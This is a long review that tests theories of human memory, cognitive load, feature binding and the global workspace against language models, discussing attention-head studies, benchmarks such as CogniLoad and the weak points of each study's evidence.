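They also tested for false memories. People who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 11% of such related words as having been on the list, compared with 5% of other new words. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accepted none. GPT-4.1 recognised words at the beginning and end of a 12-word list no better than those in the middle, but it recognised every word, so the test could not have revealed a difference.

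### Models that remember too much

Most of the failures above involve dozens or hundreds of competing items. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten tasks that people can reasonably attempt, including remembering digits, following changes in where people live, and answering questions about a story they could no longer see. The models performed close to perfectly and far better than people. All nine repeated 20 digits correctly, while people managed 6.88 on average.

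The battery also included 1-back to 3-back tasks, on which many open models did much worse in earlier studies. The difference could be due to different prompts or to the use of plain accuracy instead of $d'$.

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues then told the models to imitate people in a psychology experiment, and a further version of the instructions added that human memory is limited. Neither instruction made the models' scores consistently more human-like, though both helped many models on story recall. A model might fail to act forgetful because it is bad at predicting what a person would forget, so this failure is not itself evidence about how its memory works. The models' strong recall when they were not asked to imitate anyone is better evidence.

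Scores became more human-like when the researchers imposed a real memory limit. Their "compactor" let a model write notes in four slots, following Cowan's estimate of human capacity, and then answer using only those notes. On digit span, this brought the range of scores much closer to people's, but the mistakes still differed. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models did so 94% of the time with the compactor, which often cut the list short, and 56% of the time when they were only told that human memory is limited. In that condition, models often recalled a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely did.

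## Do attention heads retrieve information as theories of human memory say?

Some theories of human memory are specific enough to compare with a transformer part by part. In these theories, memory compares a cue with stored items and returns the content of the best match. An attention head does something similar with its query, keys and values. This is a comparison at Marr's algorithmic level.

The resemblance between attention and human memory predicts little by itself, because any system that looks things up by similarity needs something like a cue, an index and content. A theory of human memory adds a prediction only if it rules out something that attention would otherwise allow.

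### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

Suppose a model reads the words "light cat table water light cat". The obvious next word is "table", which followed "cat" the first time. Many transformers make this prediction with an induction head, an attention head that attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. One head can't do this alone, because the vector at "table" initially contains no information about "cat". The usual method takes three steps.

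1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token. The vector at "table" now also records that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query for positions that follow a "cat". The key at "table" matches it.
3. The head copies "table" to the current position, which raises the probability of "table" as the next word.

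In a second method, the early head works at the second "cat" instead. It finds the first "cat" and copies its position, 2, and the later head then attends to position 3. Both methods give the same answer, but the second method is closer to an influential theory of how people recall lists.

### Free recall and a drifting context

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to continue with a word they studied close to it, more often a later one than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a mental context that changes gradually during study:

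$$c_i=\rho\,c_{i-1}+\beta\,x_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the context after word $i$, $x_i$ is the word's contribution, and $\beta$ sets how far each word moves the context. The factor $\rho$ keeps the length of the context vector at 1. Each word becomes associated with the context just before it.

Suppose $\beta=0.6$ and $\rho=0.8$, and someone recalls the third of five unrelated words. This brings back the context in which they studied it, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the contexts of the second and fourth words and 0.64 to those of the first and fifth. The recalled word also contributes its own vector, which entered the context only after the person saw the word. It therefore resembles the contexts of later words (0.6 for the fourth and 0.48 for the fifth) but not those of earlier ones. In an equal mixture of the two, the fourth word scores 0.70 and the second 0.40, so the next word recalled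 tends to be a nearby one, and more often a later one than an earlier one.

If $\beta$ is 1, each context contains only the latest word, and the model can recall the list in strict order. The gradual, human-like pattern appears only when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

### Fitting the memory model to attention heads

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR can be written as a two-layer network that uses the second induction method. One set of associations leads from a word to its earlier context, as the early head leads from a token to its earlier position. Another set leads from that context to the next word. The match is with simplified attention that has no softmax.

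They then looked for heads in real models that behave like CMR. They gave each model 100 common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. For each head, they averaged the pre-softmax attention scores at each position from five places before the current token's first occurrence to five places after it. They searched for the CMR settings that best reproduced this profile and measured the remaining error.

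When CMR was fitted to the attention heads in GPT-2 small, the errors formed two rough groups, one near 0.1 and the other spread around 2.4, so CMR isn't flexible enough to fit every head. Close fits, with errors below 0.5, were most common in the middle and late layers, and the same was broadly true of Pythia, Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

Ji-An and colleagues compared CMR with a bell curve that had the same number of adjustable settings. For the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 models, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve. The bell curve is a weak comparison because it falls equally fast on both sides of its peak. A curve with a separate slope on each side might fit as well as CMR without any reference to memory. CMR also closely fitted a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, whereas induction heads attend to the token after that copy.

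To test whether the CMR-like heads contribute to in-context learning, Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, using 2,000 passages from the web. In most models, removing the CMR-like heads reduced this improvement more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

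But the removed heads included induction heads, which would help with this task whether or not they resemble human memory. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of the heads could be responsible. A better test would compare induction heads that are equally strong but differ in how well they fit CMR.

### Do models recall neighbouring words?

If a human-like context guides retrieval, a model that sees one word from a list again should give higher probability to several of the words around it in the list. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. The researchers averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 orders.

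After recalling a word in free recall, people are most likely to recall the word that came next in the list, then the one before it, then the words two places away. Five of the eight models clearly favoured the next word but showed no such preference for the other neighbours. Base Mistral tended to repeat the word it had just seen, and both versions of Llama showed almost no preference for any position.

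Induction heads help explain the preference for the next word. In instruction-tuned Mistral, removing the 100 strongest induction heads lowered the probability of that word from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 other heads raised it to 6.9%.

These results count against the human-like settings of CMR, but not against the setting that produces strict order. They are compatible with the gradual profiles that Ji-An and colleagues found, because those profiles show scores before softmax. If the next word's score is 3 higher than its neighbour's, softmax gives the neighbour only 5% as much weight, so a profile can look human-like in the raw scores and have almost no effect on what the model recalls.

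Llama's flat result may be due to the prompt. When Bajaj and colleagues showed instruction-tuned Llama several examples of 14-letter lists being copied, it followed a letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. This rate fell to 28% without 50 of its induction heads and to 90% without 50 others.

### Remembering when something happened

People might also use a stored context to remember the order of events, by retrieving a record of when each event occurred. Alternatively, they might work out the order from the story. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, tested these two explanations in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

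In one study, 97 people who had recently finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* judged which of two 50-word passages came first. Language models answered the same questions with the whole novel in their context window. Both people and models did better when the passages were further apart.

Pink and colleagues then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. This destroyed most of the plot, so a model that inferred order from the story should have done much worse, but neither model's accuracy changed significantly. The researchers also found that the models contain a one-dimensional code for position in the text, which a single attention head retrieves when a passage reappears. They report that this head plays a causal role in the models' answers.

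This is good evidence that the models use a record of order. It is weaker evidence about people, because no people read a shuffled novel. The code also differs from the context in CMR, since it is a single number that tracks position, whereas CMR's context is a mixture of recent words.

### What do matching equations predict?

Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, matched CMR to an older type of translation network. This network reads a sentence into a recurrent state, which it updates at each word, and uses attention to consult earlier states as it writes the translation. They compared the context that CMR brings back, on average, with the output of attention:

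$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_j^{\text{CMR}}]=\sum_i \frac{e^{k\,c_{i-1}^{\top}c_{j-1}}}{\sum_m e^{k\,c_{m-1}^{\top}c_{j-1}}}\,c_{i-1}
\qquad
\alpha_j^{\text{attention}}=\sum_i \frac{e^{h_i^{\top}h_j}}{\sum_m e^{h_m^{\top}h_j}}\,h_i$$

Here $i$ and $m$ index the studied words and $j$ is the current step of recall. The vectors $c$ are CMR's contexts, the vectors $h$ are the network's states, and $k$ sets how reliably CMR picks the best match. Both equations compare the current state with each stored state, turn the similarities into weights, and use them to take a weighted average of the stored states.

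CMR and attention match only on average, because CMR retrieves a single word and its context on each recall, while attention always retrieves a blend. If two stored contexts match equally well, CMR retrieves one of them, but attention retrieves a mixture that may resemble neither. This difference could be tested, but the shared form of the equations predicts nothing about the network that the network's own equation didn't already imply.

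Salvatore and Zhang did get a new prediction from CMR's behavior. Earlier work had shown that the best strategy for CMR is to start with the first word and recall forwards, even though the end of the list is easier to reach at first. They trained their network to recall as many words as possible, without rewarding any particular order, and it learned the same strategy. It could have learned a different one, so this is real support, but it isn't decisive, because going through a list in order helps almost any system avoid missing words.

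Salvatore and Zhang also fitted both the network and CMR to the recall of 171 people. The network had lower errors than CMR on all three measures of recall order and accuracy, but CMR predicted people better when there was less data to learn from. The network's success may therefore come more from its flexibility than from any mechanism it shares with people. The mapping also treats the network's recurrent state as the drifting context. A transformer has no such state within a layer, so their results do not apply to it directly.

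### Encoding specificity

The encoding specificity principle says that people retrieve a memory more successfully when the cues at recall overlap with those present when the memory was formed. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, used this principle to assign a role to each part of attention. The query should carry the cues, the keys should index the stored items, and the values should hold the items' content.

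To test these roles, they swapped keys or values between pairs of prompts that had the same length but different answers. For example, one prompt might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the other which city the Colosseum is in. If the first prompt gets the second's keys, the search should fail even though the content is still there, so the model should fail to answer "Paris". If it gets the second's values, the search should succeed but return "Rome". It would have counted against the account if new keys alone had made models answer "Rome", or if models had still answered "Paris" with new values.

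Dinh and colleagues ran the swaps on seven models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen2.5 14B, Phi-4 and GPT-NeoX 20B. When only the values were swapped, the models gave the other prompt's answer between 50% (OLMo 2) and 90% (Qwen2.5) of the time. When only the keys were swapped, the models gave the original answer just 30–40% of the time, approximately, but did not switch to the other prompt's answer. When both were swapped, they always gave the other prompt's answer.

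These results fit the assigned roles, but most of them follow from how attention works. Information moves between positions only as values, so new values should bring new content regardless of how human memory works. What distinguishes the human principle is its claim about the overlap between an item's original cues and those in the question, which the swaps did not vary by degrees. A stronger test would store the same item each time and vary how many of its original cues the question repeats.

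In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tested whether keywords serve as the cues. They took book passages that the models could recite exactly and set the keys of words such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" to zero in selected heads. In most models, this damaged recitation more than doing the same to random words. But keywords carry more information about a passage than most words do, so we would expect this result even if human memory worked differently.

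The procedure also does not stop attention to the keywords, although Dinh and colleagues suppose it does. A key of zero gives a score of zero, which softmax turns into a positive weight. That weight can be larger than before if the original score was negative.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Readers sometimes miss the mistake in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Cue-based retrieval theories explain this as interference. When readers reach "are", they search memory for a plural subject. "Key" is the subject and "cabinets" is plural, so each matches one cue. Sometimes readers retrieve "cabinets" and don't notice the error.

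In 2021, Ryu and Lewis proposed that attention could carry out this kind of search. Timkey and Linzen (2023) report in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* that Ryu and Lewis identified a few heads in GPT-2 small that track grammatical relations, and found attention patterns consistent with interference. But the human theory allows only one or two retrievals per word, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads all retrieving at once. The choice of heads also affects the result. Timkey and Linzen found that one of these heads showed interference only from grammatical number and another only from meaning.

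They therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head, so that it makes exactly one retrieval per word. Their linking assumption was that the subject's share of attention stands for the proportion of people who notice an error:

$$\text{share}=\frac{a_s}{a_s+a_n}$$

where $a_s$ is the verb's attention to the subject and $a_n$ its attention to the other noun. They tested it on sentences from an earlier human experiment, such as "The drawer with the knife really cuts". A drawer can't cut, but the knife makes the sentence seem more plausible.

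Misleading nouns reduced the subject's share of attention, whether they matched the verb in number or in meaning. When a noun matched in both ways, the two effects added up, as they do in people. The numbers were less close to the human results. With no misleading noun, 75–90% of people rejected the sentence, but the subject's share was only 0.53–0.56. Nouns that matched in number also interfered more than nouns that matched in meaning, whereas people showed no difference.

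The main rival account explains people's judgements by how unexpected the verb is, with no claim about retrieval. It measures this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. Surprisal reproduced the human pattern better than attention did, and it also worked in ordinary GPT-2. Timkey and Linzen showed that a single retrieval per word is enough to produce human-like interference, but their data do not favour retrieval over prediction as the cause.

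### Why stronger models fit human reading less well

People read predictable words faster, so researchers also use surprisal to predict reading times. Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also fit reading times better. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship then reversed and attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory.

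The first is memory for training data. Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million by the age of 12. A model therefore assigns a high probability to "Tupelo" as the birthplace of Elvis Presley, a fact many readers don't know.

Large models and people also differ in their memory for the text they are reading. When a passage repeats, the models predict its words with near certainty. People read it faster the second time, but the speedup is much smaller than it would be if they remembered the passage word for word.

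Transformers also show less interference between words than people do. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to find the subject of "ate", and model surprisal does not predict how much they slow down. Transformers make far fewer errors than people on sentences like the one about the key and the cabinets.

In the N-back task, by contrast, similar letters interfere badly with models' performance. Practice may explain the difference, because ordinary text constantly requires a model to match verbs with subjects. If so, we can't predict the amount of interference from the attention equation alone.

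Several studies improved the fit to reading times by making earlier words harder for a model to access, although Oh and Linzen note that the findings conflict. They also call the evidence for their explanation preliminary, because most reading data come from ordinary texts that do not control memory demands. They propose having people read texts that require remembering, for example, a short list. Researchers would vary the length of the list, the amount of text before an item returns and the item's original position. A model with human-like memory should predict the returning item less well in the same conditions as people do.

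### Gates that depend on the training task

One group of theories holds that the difficulty of managing working memory limits it more than storage does. In these theories, groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold separate items, and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, control access to them. An input gate determines whether a new item enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate determines which stored item guides the response. Learning which gate to open becomes harder as the number of items grows.

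Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, derived three predictions for transformers, which have plenty of storage but no built-in gates. First, gates should develop only when the training task requires them. Second, gates should help with new combinations of items. Third, adding items should reduce performance even though there is room to store them.

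The Brown University team trained transformers with two layers of two heads each. At every step, the network received an instruction (store or ignore), a register number (0 or 1) and a symbol. It had to indicate whether the symbol matched the one in that register, and then replace the old symbol with the new one if the instruction was "store". For example, if register 0 contains Q and the next step is "ignore, 0, T", the right answer is "different" and register 0 still contains Q.

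In the trained network, stored symbols received 86.8% of the second layer's attention and ignored symbols received 0.4%. Soni and colleagues then edited the keys and queries one part at a time. Changing "store" to "ignore" in a symbol's key moved attention away from that symbol and changed the answer in every case tested. Changing the register in the query moved attention to the symbol in the other register. The keys were therefore acting as input gates and the queries as output gates.

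Attention always involves keys and queries, so any use of it might look like this. To check, Soni and colleagues trained the same architecture on easier tasks in which each register had its own symbols. The network could then tell the registers apart by their symbols alone.

| Training task | Input gate | Output gate | Accuracy on new pairings of symbol and register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers share symbols | Yes | Yes | 99.7% |
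| Separate symbols, with ignored ones drawn from both sets | Yes | No | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols, with a third set for ignored ones | No | No | 88.6% |

The first prediction clearly held. Each gate developed only when the task required it, so the gates are not an automatic result of attention. The second prediction held for the full task. However, the network with no gates did better on new pairings than the network with only an input gate, so gating does not explain all the differences in accuracy.

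The evidence for the third prediction is weaker. Accuracy was 95.4% with three registers and averaged about 98% with two, but a network this small might do slightly worse on any harder task. Networks that had first learned the two-register task with gates learned the three-register version much faster than those first trained on a task that needed no gates. This supports the idea that the difficulty lies in learning to manage memory, although the two-register task was also more similar to the three-register one.

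The two kinds of input gate also treat ignored items differently. In the brain theories, the gate keeps an ignored item out of working memory. In a transformer, the symbol stays in the input, but the gate gives it a key that later queries do not match. Changing that key from "ignore" to "store" should therefore make the symbol available again, long after the network first read it. Soni and colleagues studied a single task and leave open whether such gates would develop in transformers trained on other tasks, such as N-back.

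## Do theories of cognitive load predict when models fail?

Soni and colleagues' networks became slightly less accurate when they had to manage a third register, even though they had room to store its symbols. Cognitive load theory explains such drops in accuracy by adding up the demands of a task and comparing the total with a fixed working-memory capacity. Sweller developed the theory to improve teaching, and several researchers now use it to explain why language models fail on long or cluttered problems.

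### Adding up three types of load

Sweller's early papers distinguished only between the load of learning and the load that interferes with it. Later versions of the theory have three types of load, which de Jong (2009) describes and criticises in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*.

- Intrinsic load comes from the material, and grows with the number of elements that a learner has to consider together. People can learn foreign words one at a time, but to understand a rule of grammar they have to relate several words to one another.
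- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If a diagram and its explanation are on different pages, the learner has to remember one while searching for the other.
- Germane load comes from building a schema, a general pattern that the learner can use again. Comparing several solved problems to find what they share is an example.

The theory adds the three together:

$$L=L_{\text{intrinsic}}+L_{\text{extraneous}}+L_{\text{germane}}$$

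Learning should suffer when $L$ exceeds the learner's capacity. For illustration, suppose that capacity is 10, an easy problem has a load of 4, a hard one has a load of 8, and a confusing layout adds 3. With the confusing layout, the easy problem's load rises to 7, which is still within capacity, but the hard one's rises to 11, which is not. The layout should therefore harm learning only when the problem is hard. This prediction is testable if someone can measure the loads.

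### The objection from education research

De Jong mainly objects that researchers often decide which type of load was present after seeing the test scores. In one study, students who practised on problems with varied cover stories reported higher load and later did better on new problems. Sweller and colleagues concluded that the extra load must have been germane. In another, students who drew their own diagrams of a text learned less than students who received finished ones, and the researchers concluded that drawing had imposed extraneous load. De Jong points out that drawing may instead have been a useful activity that was too demanding. One defender of the theory proposed that germane load becomes extraneous when it exceeds capacity, which allows the theory to accommodate either result.

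The usual measure of load does not help much. Students rate their mental effort on a single scale, often with nine points, and nobody knows which rating marks an overload. On seven-point scales, the best group in one study rated their effort at about 3 on average, while the worst group in another gave 2.5. De Jong lists 14 studies in which teaching methods led to different test results but no difference in rated load. Some researchers have asked about the three types of load separately, with inconsistent results. According to Van Dyke (2026), in *Work-in-Progress*, the developers of a widely used questionnaire now doubt that its questions on germane load measure something distinct.

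Gerjets, Scheiter and Cierniak (2009), in *The Scientific Value of Cognitive Load Theory*, agree that some of the theory's basic assumptions can't be tested, which makes it unscientific by Karl Popper's standard. They defend it using a different view of science, which allows untestable basic assumptions if researchers can derive testable hypotheses from the theory. Sweller replies, as quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, that "continual adaptation to new data" is one of the theory's main virtues, because failed replications revealed the conditions under which its effects occur. Downes answers that a theory that is simply adapted to contrary data may not be provable at all.

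Sweller's reply is reasonable when the added condition predicts something new. For example, methods that reduce extraneous load help beginners but can hinder people who already know the material. A teacher can test students' knowledge before the lesson and predict who will benefit, so this version of the theory could be proved wrong, whereas calling a load germane because the students did well predicts nothing.

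### Twenty-two models and 140 kinds of puzzle

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi et al., 2025) is a set of logic puzzles built to vary the three types of load separately in language models. Each puzzle describes a few people, for example by the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A list of statements, applied in order, then changes these descriptions. The statement "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music", for instance, applies to whoever is wearing green socks at that point. At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks.

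| Setting | Type of load it stands for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, from 1 to 10: the number of people, attributes and conditions | Intrinsic | 12 of 22 models were below 50% by level 5. GPT-5 fell from 100% to 82% between levels 1 and 10. |
| Length, from 20 to 250 statements | Germane | At 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) were above 50%. |
| Share of statements that affect the person in the question, from 5% to 95% | Extraneous, which is higher when the share is lower | Most models did worst when the share was between 25% and 50%. |

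If distractors only add extraneous load, accuracy should rise steadily as the share of relevant statements rises. In most models, accuracy fell and then recovered. GPT-5 scored highest, at 97%, when nearly all the statements were distractors, and scored 91% when nearly all were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose overall, as expected, from 38% to 53%.

The curve is probably U-shaped because raising the share of relevant statements removes distractors but also adds changes that the model has to follow, as Kaiser and colleagues suggest. With 100 statements, a share of 5% gives 5 relevant changes and 95 distractors, and a share of 50% gives 50 of each. In the shortest puzzles, a share of 5% leaves only one relevant statement. At the highest difficulty, that statement changes only about half of the person's ten attributes, so a model can often copy the right answer from the opening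 description.

A fairer test would keep the number of relevant statements the same. The existing puzzles allow this, since 50% of a 50-statement list, 25% of a 100-statement list and 10% of a 250-statement list all come to 25 relevant statements. If accuracy fell as the lists grew, the cause would be either the distractors or the length of the text. Replacing the distractors with neutral sentences would help separate the two.

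It is also unclear whether these distractors are extraneous load. A model has to check what Brent is wearing at that point to find out that a statement about green socks doesn't affect him. This checking is part of solving the puzzle, so it could just as easily count as intrinsic load under the theory.

### Is a longer puzzle a germane load?

Kaiser and colleagues use puzzle length as a stand-in for germane load because a long puzzle requires sustained work to keep a coherent picture of the situation. They acknowledge that this is an abstraction. In the theory, however, germane load is the effort of building a schema that helps with later problems. Each CogniLoad puzzle is random and separate from the others, and the model's weights don't change between them, so a model cannot improve with practice. Accuracy fell with length in all 22 models, but longer puzzles also have more relevant changes,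 more distractors and more text, and any of these could be the reason.

A model could show this decline without a capacity limit. Suppose that on each statement it has the same small probability of making a mistake that ruins its final answer, however many statements came before. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 89% of the puzzles with 20 statements, which implies an error rate of about 0.6% per statement. We can use that rate to predict its accuracy on longer puzzles.

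| Statements | Predicted from a constant error rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 66% |
| 100 | 56% | 48% |
| 250 | 23% | 27% |

The match is only approximate, partly because the averages mix easy and hard puzzles and a model can guess correctly after losing track. But the number of chances to make a mistake is enough to explain most of the decline.

The same rival account complicates the best evidence for a shared capacity. In 17 of the 22 models, difficulty and length together reduced accuracy by more than their separate effects would predict, and difficulty also made distractors more harmful. A fixed capacity would produce this pattern, which resembles the finding that the confusing layout did harm only when the problem was hard. But if greater difficulty raised the error rate from 1% to 2% per statement, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard puzzles would grow from 15 percentage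 points at 20 statements to 24 at 50, even if no capacity limit were exceeded. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction. A defender of the theory could say that these models have spare capacity, but would need a way to measure it that doesn't rely on their accuracy.

Some failures on long puzzles occurred simply because the model ran out of tokens. The experimenters allowed about 32,000 tokens for the prompt and response together. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer reasoning than GPT-5, so it ran out on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles, compared with 32 for GPT-5.

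### Irrelevant text or just more text?

In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) tried to separate the effect of irrelevant material from that of length. His test, the Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, uses 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages. He mixed in passages from unrelated documents, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the material was irrelevant. In another condition, he put all the irrelevant passages first. To control for length, he padded the relevant passages with text from public-domain literature.

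Of the five models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave results that we can interpret. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B scored 0% in every condition, including the one with no irrelevant text, and GPT-4o often failed to give a final answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|
| Relevant passages only | 85% |
| Literary padding | 82% |
| 20% irrelevant passages | 82% |
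| 50% irrelevant passages | 78% |
| 80% irrelevant passages | 72% |
| Irrelevant passages first | 78% |

Adapala concludes that irrelevance, not length, caused the decline. But the literary padding is also irrelevant to the questions, so the comparison shows at most that one kind of irrelevant text does more harm than another. The ten-point difference between the padding and the heaviest load is about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence from a single model.

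Interference between similar items would explain the difference without assuming a general capacity. Passages from factual documents resemble the evidence the model needs, whereas a passage from a novel usually does not. This explanation also fits Adapala's finding that when irrelevant passages came first, they did more harm if they were similar to the main task, with a correlation of 0.42 for Gemini. Guo and colleagues had found a much larger effect of this kind, in which old values caused GPT-4o to make errors but neutral text of similar length did not.

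Adapala's own theory predicts, more specifically, that performance drops sharply once the relevant and irrelevant tokens together exceed the model's capacity, $W$. Gemini's average fell gradually, which could fit the theory if different questions crossed the threshold at different loads, but he did not estimate $W$ or check individual questions for a sudden drop. He also attributes the three scores of 0% to questions that exceeded the models' capacity for intrinsic load, but without a separate estimate of that capacity, this only restates that the models failed.

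### Reading and doing arithmetic at once

Baddeley and Hitch slowed people's reasoning by making them remember digits at the same time. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, adapted this approach to seven language models. They predicted the kind of error as well as the number. Under high load, people rely more on plausibility and less on grammar, so they may read "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail.

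The experiment had three conditions.

1. In the single task, the model read an ordinary sentence and answered a yes-or-no question about it.
2. In the noisy single task, arithmetic problems alternated with the words, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and the model had to ignore them.
3. In the dual task, the model read the same mixture but solved the arithmetic before it answered the question.

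If load affects models as it affects people, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences should be largest in the dual task. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini mostly showed this pattern, although the last two stayed close to 100% correct throughout. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the gap generally widened when the arithmetic was simply present in the text, and having to solve it made no clear difference.

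The noisy condition is a better length control than Adapala's because the model receives the same sentence and the same arithmetic in both cases. It also allows another explanation for the four models that changed as soon as the text became noisy, because a reader who thinks a sentence has been garbled has good reason to guess the plausible meaning, even with memory to spare.

That account does not explain why the three models changed further in the dual task. These three models most often misread implausible sentences whose main words form a plausible sequence without the small grammatical words. GPT-4o, for instance, had trouble with sentences like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", which reduces to "bartender blend cocktail". Sums with 30-digit numbers caused the most errors.

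But in the dual task, the model also writes out solutions to the sums before it answers the question, which puts more text between the sentence and the answer. Longer numbers lengthen that text as well as making the sums harder. Emura and Sugawara could control for this by having the model copy numbers of the same length without adding them. If copying widened the gap just as much, the demands of calculation would not be the cause.

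The human comparison is tentative. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people but kept data only from the 14 who met their accuracy criteria, and they did not run a statistical test on such a small group. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy task and 6.4 in the dual task.

### Measuring load before the failure

Saying that a model failed because its load was too high is circular if the failure is the only evidence that the load was high. To avoid this, researchers have to measure load in one set of trials and use that measurement to predict failures in another.

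A second task can provide such a measure. In studies of people, a student might study a lesson while pressing a button whenever the screen changes colour. Slower responses would indicate that the lesson is using more of the student's capacity. De Jong sees one advantage over a questionnaire, which is that this method measures load as it occurs, but notes that education researchers seldom use it.

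An experimenter could give a language model several puzzles, each paired with the same secondary task, such as remembering ten random digits, and rank the puzzles by how much they reduce memory for the digits. If all tasks draw on one capacity, the ranking should stay about the same with a different secondary task, such as remembering ten words. It should also predict which new pairs of tasks the model will fail. Interference theories predict that the ranking will change, because puzzles full of numbers should most impair memory for digits and puzzles full of words should most impair memory for words. The experimenter would have to keep the length of the prompts and answers the same, for the same reasons as in the sentence study.

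Another approach is to look for load inside the model. *Cognitive Load Traces* (2025) represents intrinsic, extraneous and germane load as quantities that change while a model generates text. It calculates them from proxies that include attention entropy, key–value cache misses and how stable the model's token choices are. These proxies do not depend on whether the answer is right, so they can predict an error before it occurs, and the paper reports that they do.

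However, the proxies could predict failures without measuring load. Attention entropy can rise just because the text is longer, since evenly spread attention has an entropy of 4.6 over 100 positions and 6.9 over 1,000. High entropy also doesn't necessarily indicate strain. In Gong's N-back experiments, most pretrained models did best when he made their attention slightly flatter than normal, which raises its entropy. To support the linking assumption, researchers would need to change a proxy directly while keeping the text the same, and show that errors follow. They would also need a reason to assign each proxy to one type of load, or the three types would be as hard to tell apart in models as they are in students.

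### Confusing the features of similar objects

Feature binding is the problem of keeping track of which features belong to which object. Someone who glimpses a red X and a green T may report seeing a red T. According to one theory, this happens when a person processes several objects at once using the same representations of colour and shape. Attending to the objects one at a time prevents the mix-ups but takes longer.

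Unlike cognitive load theory, the binding theory specifies which scenes should cause trouble. Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, predicted that models would make more errors when objects share features in ways that make them easy to confuse. They counted sets of three objects in which one object shares its colour with the second and its shape with the third. A scene with four objects that all differ in colour and shape contains no such sets, while a scene with a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square contains four. If load depended only on the number of objects, it would be the same for both scenes, but the binding theory predicts more errors in the second.

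Vision-language models did make more errors when describing scenes with more of these sets. As the number of objects grew, the models also got worse at finding a target with a particular combination of colour and shape, but they could still find a target with a unique colour. People's search times show a similar contrast. Campbell and colleagues could calculate the risk of confusion from each picture before testing any model on it, so the explanation did not depend on the models' failures.

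Those models date from 2024, and their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. A later paper, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (2025), reports that vision-language models bind features using an internal index of each object's position, which does not depend on the object's appearance, and traces binding errors to failures of this index. Location is thought to help people bind features too, but this does not imply that people and models use the same algorithm. Researchers can test the theory by swapping the indices of a red circle and a green square inside the model, because it predicts which colour the model will then assign to each shape.

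## What did global workspace theory lead researchers to find in Claude?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested a much broader theory than the one about feature binding. They based their experiments on what global workspace theory says about conscious thought in people, swapping concepts such as "spider" and "ant" inside Claude's activations and checking whether its answers changed to match.

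### The theory and the five properties

Baars's theory starts from the fact that most of the brain's processing is unconscious. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) gives the example of a specialised process that turns the sound of a familiar language into recognisable speech, largely in isolation from other processes. A new task may require several such processes to share their results, and Baars proposed that they do this through the workspace, which all of them can read. Some of these processes produce speech, which is why people can usually say what they are conscious of.

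Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed the neuronal version of the theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this version relies on neurons with long-range connections, which are densest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. These neurons amplify the selected information, keep it active and spread it across the cortex.

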